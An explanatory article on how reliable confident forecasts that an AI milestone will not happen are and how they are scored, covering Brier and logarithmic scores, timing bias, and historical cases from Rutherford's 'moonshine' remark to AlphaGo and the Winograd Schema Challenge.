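# Confident forecasts that an AI development will not happen: how reliable they are and how they are judged

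## What a negative forecast claims and how it is scored

A negative forecast is a forecast that a stated event will not happen, by a deadline or ever. In artificial intelligence (AI), the event is usually a milestone, which is a described achievement whose arrival people can check, such as a gold-medal score in a mathematics contest. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have made negative forecasts about AI for decades, alongside equally confident forecasts that human-level machines would arrive soon. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, count both as full predictions, since a prediction is anything that narrows what people expect of the future. For example, someone who accepts that perpetual-motion machines are impossible expects a different future from someone who still hopes for one.

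People mostly use anecdotes to argue about how far such forecasts deserve trust, though the question is empirical. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) noticed that believers in long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts and sceptics list a few that failed badly. A better assessment requires knowing what each forecaster claimed, with what confidence, and how often claims made with that confidence come true.

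### Four claims that sound alike

In conversation, speakers switch between four claims that are easy to confuse but commit them to quite different things: "machines will never do this", "machines will not do this by 2035", "machines will not do this with the present method" and "I see no way for a machine to do this".

One counterexample refutes a forecast that something will never happen, but only a proof or a law of nature can confirm it. Some philosophers have offered such proofs about AI. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a sentence that a consistent formal system can state but not prove. Armstrong and Sotala say the argument has a hidden assumption that a program running on a real machine is more like a logically omniscient formal system than like a person. They suggest keeping a weaker claim that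 can be checked, which is that self-reference will cause problems in advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with. Other "never" claims may be impossible to check. John Searle's Chinese Room argument is that running a program is not enough for understanding, and on some versions of it, even a machine that behaved exactly like a human would not be a counterexample.

A forecast that a particular method will not produce a development rules out one route and leaves the date open. The physicist David Deutsch claimed in 2012 that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology. His claim would still hold if AI arrived next year, as long as the new understanding came first. Anyone who wants to test a claim like this must define the method beforehand. Otherwise a success won't settle the claim, because people can argue about whether the successful system, perhaps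 a language model with search and other tools attached, still uses the old method.

A researcher who says "I see no way to do it" is reporting on their knowledge. In an earlier essay, *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser described conversations with leading scientists who agreed that the future is very hard to predict, then immediately said that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. He suspects that researchers who are close to a problem and see no way to solve it conclude that the solution is far off. Ignorance should widen the range of plausible dates at both ends, not move the whole range later. He also suspects a double standard, in which saying "not soon" feels like scientific caution even when the speaker is as certain as the enthusiast who says "soon".

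A reader of Muehlhauser's essay asked how he could call anyone overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Muehlhauser conceded the point and withdrew the charge, but he maintained that a person cannot consistently claim to know little about the future and also set firm lower bounds on when a technology will arrive. Another reader pointed out that some pessimism is well founded. For example, engineers understand near-light-speed travel well enough to see that every practical form of propulsion falls far short. So "I see no way" carries weight when the speaker can measure the shortfall. Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between "grind", progress that comes from known kinds of work and money, and "insight", progress that depends on a new idea. People estimate grind reasonably well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when the Riemann hypothesis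 will be proved, which would take insight.

### Resolution criteria

To be scored by ordinary methods, a negative forecast needs a deadline, as in "not by year Y". The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes forecasts of this kind when he gives a "no earlier than" year for an event. If the deadline passes without the event, the forecast can be scored as correct. Forecasters should also set the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened, in advance.

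Old forecasts often lack clearly defined terms. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. A negative forecast from 1983, that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number of farms" before 2000, left "large" and "significant" undefined. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to score.

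*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) applies a "clairvoyance test" to forecasting questions. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what the words meant. Even a precise question can be hard to score if data are missing. Muehlhauser mentions a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, for which later researchers found two sources, neither with figures for that exact year. A contest with a fixed date and published marks avoids most of these problems, which is one reason the Mathematical Olympiad forecasts from a 2022 tournament are useful.

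Judges also make mistakes, which matter most for near-certain forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5% in an earlier project that resolved machine-generated questions by automated search, and notes that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. Such errors hardly matter for a 50% forecast, but when a forecaster is 99.5% sure of "no", the chance of a wrong ruling may exceed the 0.5% chance she gives the event.

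### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Claims made with 90% confidence should hold about nine times in ten, and if a forecaster gives 2% to each of many events, about one in fifty should happen. Forecasters need to state their confidence as a number, because people use words like "unlikely" for very different probabilities.

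Forecasters are sometimes not confident enough in saying "no". In Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, experts gave bad political events an average probability of about 45%, but 22% of them occurred. Users of the forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus also overestimated the chance that a question would resolve "yes", according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. Tetlock and colleagues found errors in both directions among people forecasting slow political change, who overestimated the risk that countries would acquire nuclear weapons and underestimated the risk that borders would move. None of this is evidence about AI milestones, but it is a reason not to presume that someone who says "no" is overconfident.

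Good calibration also does not require much skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope. He is perfectly calibrated even though he knows nothing about them. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration on this small set is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true, but her forecasts are more useful.

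The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the conclave example, the informed forecaster averages 0.0085 and the ignorant one 0.0099. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he warned that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here.

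Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 2% chance and another gives it 10%. If it happens, they score 0.98² = 0.960 and 0.90² = 0.810. If it does not, they score 0.02² = 0.0004 and 0.10² = 0.01. The more confident forecaster's score is therefore better by about 0.01 if the milestone does not happen and worse by 0.15 if it does.

Whether a 2% or a 10% forecast scores better on average depends on how often such events occur. If their frequency is *p*, a constant forecast *f* has an average Brier score of *f*² − 2*pf* + *p*. The two forecasts have equal averages when *p* is 6%, their midpoint, so the 2% forecaster does better only if such events happen less than 6% of the time. A single outcome cannot show whether they do. If the milestone is reached, the 10% forecaster scores better on that question, but both forecasters thought it unlikely, and either may still be well calibrated over a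 career.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that the score is too lenient towards forecasts that an event is impossible. For an event with a true chance of 10%, he compares forecasts of zero and 25%. The forecast of zero gets the better average score, 0.100 against 0.1125 (lower is better), even though the event happens one time in ten. Jewson admits that his objection rests on intuition. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) is milder, and accepts that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Overconfidence is more dangerous when people make plans based on a forecast that something will not happen.

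*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, with the sign reversed here so that lower is better. If the milestone arrives, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 2.30, one who gave it 2% scores 3.91, one who gave it 0.1% scores 6.91, and one who gave it zero scores infinity. The Brier scores for the 2% and 0.1% forecasts are nearly the same, at 0.960 and 0.998.

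Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. A forecaster who knows only that a certain kind of event has a 5% chance, and always gives 5%, averages 0.0475, while the best constant forecast for coin tosses, 50%, averages 0.25. A long list of "no" forecasts about improbable events will therefore score well regardless of the forecaster's skill. One remedy is to compare the forecaster with a rule that always predicts no change. Tetlock and colleagues did this for the spread of nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, five of their 42 questions ended in a change, so a rule that always gave change a 0% chance would have scored 0.119. Specialists beat the no-change rule by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, so skill at that range is possible. On border changes, specialists did no better than other forecasters.

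### How many forecasts a test of high confidence needs

High confidence is hard to test because misses should be rare. If fifty independent "no" forecasts each have a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. That chance falls to 0.5% if each forecast has only a 90% chance of being right, and rises to 78% if each has a 99.5% chance. A clean record of fifty is therefore strong evidence that the forecaster's "no" deserves more than 90% confidence, but very weak evidence for choosing between 98% and 99.5%. Misses are also ambiguous, because a forecaster whose forecasts are right 98% of the time still has about a 26% chance of two or more misses in fifty.

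A forecaster needs about 150 correct forecasts in a row to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that their forecasts are right at least 98% of the time. Showing 99.5% takes about 600, and hardly anybody has made that many dated forecasts about AI.

A miss also counts for more than a hit. The milestone's arrival is five times as probable under a 10% forecast as under a 2% forecast, while its failure to arrive is only 1.09 times as probable under the 2% forecast. It therefore takes about nineteen hits to offset one miss, so it is fair for people to remember the miss as long as they also count the hits.

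All these figures assume independent forecasts, but forecasts about one technology are not independent. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with an election. A forecaster who answers many questions about American policy in 2025 is largely answering one question, who won the presidency in 2024, so the whole record may rest on a few correct guesses. In AI, the shared factor is often a general method. If one way of training models suddenly works much better than expected, negative forecasts about mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis may all prove wrong in the same year.

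Suppose, as a toy example, that there is a 4% chance of a breakthrough that would give each of the fifty events a 50% chance, and that none of them can happen without it. Each event still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that all fifty forecasts hold rises from 36% to 96%. In the other 4% of cases, about 25 forecasts fail together. A clean record is then little stronger evidence than one forecast that held, and critics may count a single mistake as 25 separate failures.

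Correlation also distorts contests. A forecaster who answers every question according to one view of the shared factor is more likely to finish first than one who reports honest probabilities, but also more likely to finish near the bottom. Paleka and colleagues conclude that rankings tend to overstate the winner's ability. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new starting dates, so that no single hidden factor decides the results.

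### The timing problem

A forecast that something will not happen by a deadline can be proved wrong at any time before the deadline, but it can't be proved right until the deadline passes. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes a hundred forecasts, each with 90% confidence, that various milestones will not arrive within ten years, about ten will fail. After four years, perhaps four have failed and the other 96 are unresolved. Counting only the resolved forecasts at that point would make the forecaster seem wrong every time.

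Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, names and measures this effect. His example is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, the Ridgecrest earthquakes reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of anything above 6.7. Such early events make the forecasts look too low, because areas without a large earthquake so far can't be counted as correct negatives until 2038. Lehmann then simulated 100,000 random events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each, and checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. The forecaster's probabilities seemed too low at every check before the last deadline, and the apparent error disappeared at that deadline.

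The effect appears in real records too. Lehmann collected 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 resolved events, 35 of which (1.7%) had resolved even though their deadlines fell after the collection date. Including them raised the rate at which events occurred by 1.47 percentage points at the same forecast probabilities. A shift of that size matters little for a forecaster who gives probabilities of 50%, but it would nearly double the apparent miss rate of one who is 98% confident that events will not happen.

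Early results are especially likely to mislead on AI questions, because many have distant dates and the developments that arrive early are counted first. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions that asked for the date of an AI development. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted. This doesn't show that forecasters generally predicted dates that were too late, because developments that take longer than predicted are more likely to be among the questions still open. The paper therefore also compared the results with the probabilities forecasters had given. They had given four questions a 25 to 50% chance of resolving by then, and one did, which is about what they should have expected.

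Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not yet passed, including those that have already failed. This temporarily discards true information about the failures. Likewise, a forecast of "not by 2035" that still holds in 2026 does not yet count as a success. Lehmann prefers forecasts that spread their probability over individual years, because a judge can then score the years that have passed and leave the rest unscored.

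### What a longer horizon does to confidence

A negative forecast also deserves less confidence the longer the period it covers. If an event has a constant 5% chance each year, "not this year" deserves 95% confidence, but "not in ten years" deserves only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), because the event must fail to happen in all ten years. Tetlock and colleagues give the general formula for the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* years as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, where *f* is the yearly chance. A 1% yearly risk therefore grows to 63.4% over a century. They describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk adds up. A person who applies the yearly figure to the whole period will be far too confident that the event won't happen.

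| Yearly chance of the event | Not within 1 year | Not within 5 years | Not within 10 years | Not within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 7% |

The formula can also convert a long-range forecast into a yearly chance. Someone who is 98% sure that a milestone will not arrive within ten years is implying an average yearly chance of about 0.2%, a figure few people would give if asked about a single year. A good record on one-year forecasts also does not show that someone's long-range forecasts are reliable. If the yearly chance is 5%, a commentator who says "not this year" every January will be right in nineteen years out of twenty, but the event is more likely than not to arrive within fourteen years.

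A constant yearly chance probably fits earthquakes better than technology. The chance of reaching a milestone in a given year tends to rise as researchers get closer to it. When it does, a ten-year "no" calculated from this year's chance is too confident, even if the compounding is correct. The chance can also fall if money runs out or a method stalls.

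## Scientists who said a technology was far away

Arguments about confident "no" forecasts often begin with old quotations from experts who were wrong. Muehlhauser's essay *Overconfident Pessimism* opens with three, from the physicist Ernest Rutherford on atomic power, the aircraft builder Wilbur Wright on flight, and the mathematician George Polya on machines that draw probabilistic inferences. Polya thought nobody could ever build one. Muehlhauser gives no source for Polya's remark, and the word "probabilistic" is in square brackets, so it may not be Polya's own. The remarks by Rutherford and Wright are better documented, and a third traceable case comes from AI.

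### Rutherford on atomic power

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a British Association meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Reporters recorded his words differently. *The Times*, as reproduced by Today in Science History, reported him as saying that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, called such expectations "the merest moonshine", and a press cable in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), was just as sweeping. But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which Rutherford referred only to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The qualified remark was true of the methods of 1933, but the unqualified one was a forecast with no end date, and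 it failed within a decade.

Rutherford had good evidence about those methods. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his Cambridge laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more energy than the proton carried, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus, according to Badash and colleagues. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the protons together carried about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

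The solution came from the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in the same laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome found that slow neutrons transform nuclei better than fast ones, and in January 1936 Rutherford said that this opened new possibilities if someone could produce slow neutrons cheaply and in quantity. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech. (Muehlhauser gives eighteen years, which fits the first reactor to generate electricity.)

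Accelerators like Cockcroft and Walton's never became a source of power, so Rutherford was right about the method he had measured. He had no comparable evidence about undiscovered methods, and he may have been less sure in private. Around 1930, he had suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence.

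### Wilbur Wright on flight

In Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright described his own failed forecast. According to Aviation Quotations, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which Wilbur recalled predicting that men would fly someday, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. All three versions are recollections, and none includes a probability.

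The Wright brothers had just finished a discouraging summer. Their 1901 glider set a distance record of 389 feet, but it produced much less lift than their formula predicted. They suspected an error in the formula, either in the lift measurements published by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal or in a standard coefficient. If the formula was wrong, the shortfall showed that the brothers did not yet know how much lift a wing gives, not that flight was fifty years away. *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not be relied upon* quotes Fred C. Kelly as saying that Orville later saw it this way.

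That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. The timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers* lists between 700 and 1,000 glides in 1902, the longest more than 622 feet. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights. The last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*.

Wilbur told his Paris audience that the mistake had led him to avoid predictions ever since, but he had made a negative forecast earlier that year. In a letter of 1 January, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1908), he stood by an earlier prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. This time he based his forecast on his rivals' rate of progress, comparing a French machine of 1906 with those of 1907. He also noted that three aviation pioneers in France had wrongly predicted two years earlier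 that France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

This was a better basis than his disappointment in 1901, but the forecast is hard to score. Wright did not say in the letter when the five years began or what would count as an independent solution. A French powered machine had already flown in late October 1906, according to Dayton History Books, so he must have meant more than leaving the ground.

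### A hundred years for Go

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Soon afterwards Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, told a reporter that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The reporter recalled the remark almost twenty years later in a *New York Times* article.

Go offers far more possible moves than chess, and searching through enormous numbers of positions, the method that won at chess, worked badly in Go. Some programmers concluded that a strong program would need something like human pattern recognition, but ChessBase's *Forget chess* argued that a brute-force solution would probably come first. In July 2014, *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto) reported that Go was still beyond the best programs.

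Fifteen months later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world (Wikipedia, *Computer Go*). AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions, so neither camp had quite foreseen the method.

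Hut suggested a hundred years, but it took about nineteen. He had said "may" rather than claiming certainty, and he was right that Go would take much longer than the victory at chess might imply. A 1997 forecast of "not within fifteen years" would have been correct. However, the programs' poor results in 2014 gave almost no warning that one would beat a professional the next year.

### From "I see no way" to "not for fifty years"

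Muehlhauser uses Wright as his main example of someone who sees no solution and takes that as evidence that the solution is far off. He does not think Wright wanted flight to be far off, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation. He adds that technologies such as fusion and AI feel abstract, which may also make them feel distant in time.

One of Muehlhauser's readers suggested that scientists are playing a role. "We know very little about the future" and "AI is fifty years off" both sound sober, so a scientist may agree to both without noticing that they conflict. The role also favors predicting "not soon", because a scientist who wrongly predicts "soon" looks like a mere enthusiast, while one who wrongly predicts "not soon" loses little prestige. These explanations are plausible, but they are conjectures from anecdotes and conversations, and neither Muehlhauser nor his reader offers an experiment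 to distinguish between them.

Muehlhauser thinks that pleading ignorance about a technology conflicts with setting a firm lower bound on when it will arrive. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a technology is more than fifty years away gives it, on average, about a 0.2% chance of arriving in each of those years. They would need to know a great deal about the problem to defend so low a figure over half a century.

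Still, forecasters who don't know how a problem will be solved can sometimes estimate a minimum time to its solution. Armstrong and Sotala remark that the age of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics, is some evidence that nobody is about to prove it. As a rough rule, if a problem has been open for *N* years, and today is a random moment in the time it stays open, the chance that it will stay open for another *t* years is *N*/(*N* + *t*). In 2012, when the Riemann hypothesis was 153 years old, this rule gave a 94% chance that it would not be proved within ten years and a 75% chance that it would not be proved within fifty. People had been forecasting human-level AI since about 1950, so in 2012 the rule gave only about a 55% chance that it would not arrive within fifty years.

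The rule is crude because it ignores everything except age. But it suggests that someone who knows little can be fairly confident that a technology won't arrive within a few years. To be confident that it won't arrive within fifty years, they need evidence about the problem itself.

### The forecasts that held

Muehlhauser withdrew his charge of overconfidence because of the objection that he had not counted the pessimistic predictions that came true. The same objection applies to any list of failed forecasts. If scientists make 1,000 forecasts that various technologies will not arrive within twenty years, each with 95% confidence, and they are perfectly calibrated, about fifty will fail. Those fifty are enough for a long list, while no one collects the 950 that hold because they are uninteresting.

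Muehlhauser links to six lists of failed negative predictions and recommends reading them as a corrective. A reader complained that such lists cite their sources poorly and that some entries may not be predictions. For instance, a remark that there was little demand for computers in 1943 may have been true of the computers that existed then.

People who compile these lists also choose which speaker to quote. Scientists disagreed about the prospects for atomic energy, but Muehlhauser repeats a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that when atomic energy was five years off, it still looked fifty years off or impossible. Badash and colleagues report that after Rutherford's speech, three American scientists told the press they agreed with him, but H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that the discovery of new principles had ended. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators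 at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1935 Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel Prize speech. A few weeks later, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote useful energy seemed.

Negative forecasts that held are easy to find. In 1914, Rutherford said that controlling the rate of radioactive decay, which H. G. Wells had imagined in a novel about atomic bombs, did not look promising. Atomic power eventually came from a different process. Rutherford also assured a friend, who may have feared a disaster, that if atoms could be made to disintegrate in that way, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". In AI, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years. It took forty, so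 anyone who predicted that it would not happen by 1967 was right.

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Fifteen had failed by 2012, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. A sceptic who had said "not by then" to each of the fifteen would have been right every time. But that record is much weaker evidence than fifteen independent successes, because the same fact settled every case, namely that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012.

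These examples cannot show how often confident negative forecasts turn out to be right, because they were chosen as selectively as the lists of failures. Estimating that rate would require collecting every forecast of a certain kind before knowing how it turned out.

### Grounds for a confident "no"

A proof is the strongest ground for forecasting that something will not happen. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass. Proofs are less useful when they establish something slightly different from the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can perform better than average in every possible circumstance. An algorithm could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the argument does not rule out AI.

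A physical limit is a strong reason to forecast that something will not happen if the limit covers every way it could happen. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out every perpetual-motion machine. Rutherford's measurements covered only one way of releasing energy from a nucleus, which was to hit it with particles from an accelerator. The shortfall he found was a factor of six million, a strong reason for pessimism about accelerators. A sixfold shortfall would have been a weak one, since engineers often improve machines that much. But his measurements gave no information about using neutrons instead.

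When nobody can measure how far away a solution is, easier versions of the problem may help. One of Muehlhauser's readers noted that the Lindelöf hypothesis, which mathematicians would expect to prove before the Riemann hypothesis, also seems out of reach. If even the easier problem looks distant, the harder one probably is too. By contrast, the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein had a specific plan for the classification of finite simple groups, a huge project in algebra, and people thought the plan might reach the full result. The reader was unsure how to apply the test to AI, and in particular whether practical successes in machine learning counted as solving the easier problems.

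Muehlhauser suggested building a model with many parts and checking as many of them as possible against data. A negative forecast from such a model would deserve more confidence than an expert's general impression, because observers could find out which parts were wrong before the deadline.

### Insight and steady effort

How firm a lower bound can be also depends on whether a technology needs what Armstrong and Sotala call grind or insight. A forecaster can estimate how long grind will take by comparing the work left with how fast people are doing it. Project leaders are often good at this when they are not directly involved in the project they are judging. Even video games, which require plenty of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to their announced dates. The same calculation gives a lower bound. For example, if a power station takes six years to build and nobody has begun,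 it will not produce electricity within three years.

When a technology depends on a new insight, forecasters have nothing comparable to measure. Armstrong and Sotala say that forecasts of insight need much larger error bars, and that AI is harder to forecast than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove, but nobody knows which ideas AI requires. The uncertainty would be somewhat smaller if any one of several ideas were enough, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming that. Larger error bars extend towards the present as well as into the distant future, so the need for an insight weakens any claim that AI can't arrive before a certain date, even when it makes a late date more likely.

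The work that follows an insight can still set a minimum time before a technology arrives. Four years passed between the discovery of fission and the Chicago reactor, and about two between the Wrights' wind tunnel and their first powered flight. Someone in 1937 could have been confident that no atomic power station would open within two years, even with no idea when fission would be discovered. The same reasoning would not have justified equal confidence that none would open within twenty years.

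A forecaster also has to show which kind of progress is needed. Armstrong and Sotala criticise people who predict that AI will arrive once computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, without showing that no new ideas are needed. A sceptic who says that AI must wait for a conceptual breakthrough likewise has to show that more work with existing ideas would not be enough. It may also be hard to tell beforehand which kind of progress is needed. One of Muehlhauser's readers thought that engineers might achieve nuclear fusion just by doing more work with existing ideas. A date calculated on that assumption would probably be too late, since it would not allow for new ideas that speed up the work.

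Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and poorly on unique events without it. Rutherford's laboratory could measure how often protons hit nuclei, but he had no way to practise predicting when discoveries would be made. Knowledge of the field also seems to have made little difference to the dates people chose for human-level AI. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 21 of 62 expert forecasts put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts.

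### Ways to test one's own pessimism

The most general remedy Muehlhauser recommends is to "consider the opposite", which means asking why one's first judgement might be wrong. He quotes a 2004 review by Larrick, who argues that people usually judge from too narrow a sample of the evidence and that the question makes them look for more. In an experiment by Soll and Klayman that Larrick cites, people gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer, but only 30 to 40% of the ranges did. When they estimated the low and high ends in separate stages, and so had to think of reasons for each, the figure rose to nearly 60%.

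That is a large improvement but still well below 80%. The early end of the range matters most in a technology forecast, so the forecaster should ask what would have to happen for the technology to arrive soon. Muehlhauser cites no experiment that tested the method on technology dates.

One of his readers proposed a more specific exercise, adapted from the "premortem", in which planners imagine that their project has failed and ask why. A pessimist would imagine that the technology exists twenty years from now and ask how people got it. Badash and colleagues report that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave this kind of answer in 1934, identifying a discovery that should change other physicists' minds. He said that atomic energy seemed out of reach with charged particles, but that if somebody found a neutron-triggered reaction that releases more neutrons, "one is all set".

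However, an imagined way of developing a technology may not work out. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether cyclists would soon light their way with discs of radium, but this did not happen. Pretending to look back from the future can reveal possibilities that a forecaster has missed, but she still has to judge how likely they are. Another reader of Muehlhauser's essay said that the exercise had never given them a new idea.

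Calibration training gives forecasters the feedback that long-range predictions lack. They write down many short-term forecasts with a probability for each, then check the results. Weather forecasters get this feedback constantly, and Muehlhauser says this is why they are so much more accurate than most other experts. He advises people who want to correct excessive pessimism to record plenty of negative forecasts. He says several studies found that training in one subject improves calibration in another, but he knew of none showing that practice on short-term questions improves long-term forecasts. One reader observed that users of the forecasting site PredictionBook were mostly well calibrated except when they gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, the range that includes people's most confident negative forecasts.

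## Naming the simplest task that AI will not manage

Scientists who called a technology distant seldom named both a task and a date. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes a conference panel of AI researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve in the next two years.

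Nobody answered at first, and then two panellists spoke, more hesitantly than they had about AGI. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other felt quite confident that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding, whatever techniques researchers used. The best recent score was between 50 and 60%.

Yudkowsky thought the silence mattered more than the answers, because someone who knows enough to rule out a development for ten years should have a list ready of much smaller things that won't happen in two. He concluded that most people who confidently call AGI distant are not relying on any model of how the field progresses. He also cited a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 machine-learning researchers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better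 and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset who answered a similar question about every task gave 44 years.

The silence has other possible explanations. To name the *least* impressive impossible feat, a panellist had to look for the point where their own confidence started to weaken. They could have been certain that no robot would run a hospital within two years, but that would not have answered the question. Forecasts made near that point should therefore fail more often than the same person's other "no" forecasts. The panellists may also have feared embarrassment. Yudkowsky joked that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and would have his researchers do anything they named that was not impossible enough.

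### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. In his best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," a reader knows at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test works. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes which noun a pronoun refers to. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A simple rule, such as choosing the nearest noun, is right for only one sentence in each pair, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%. Levesque also excluded pairs that word associations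 would solve. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "so fast" is too easy, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

The panellist's forecast held. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that it had one year left, which puts the deadline around the end of 2018. He mentioned a new paper with scores of up to 70%, still below the threshold. On the original set of 285 sentences, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance scored only 57.1% in 2018. That year, systems built on the language model BERT did no better on a related test, WNLI, than a program that always gave the most common answer.

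The forecast would probably have failed if the panellist had said three years instead of two. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences. In June another group scored 89.0% on WNLI, and in November a third group scored 90.1% on the same 273 sentences. As in Go, scores were poor shortly before the breakthrough, so they were of little use in predicting it.

The score in the panellist's forecast mattered because people thought a program would need common sense to reach it. Some researchers doubted this from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who had composed most of the schemas, that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the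 schemas, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to score far above chance.

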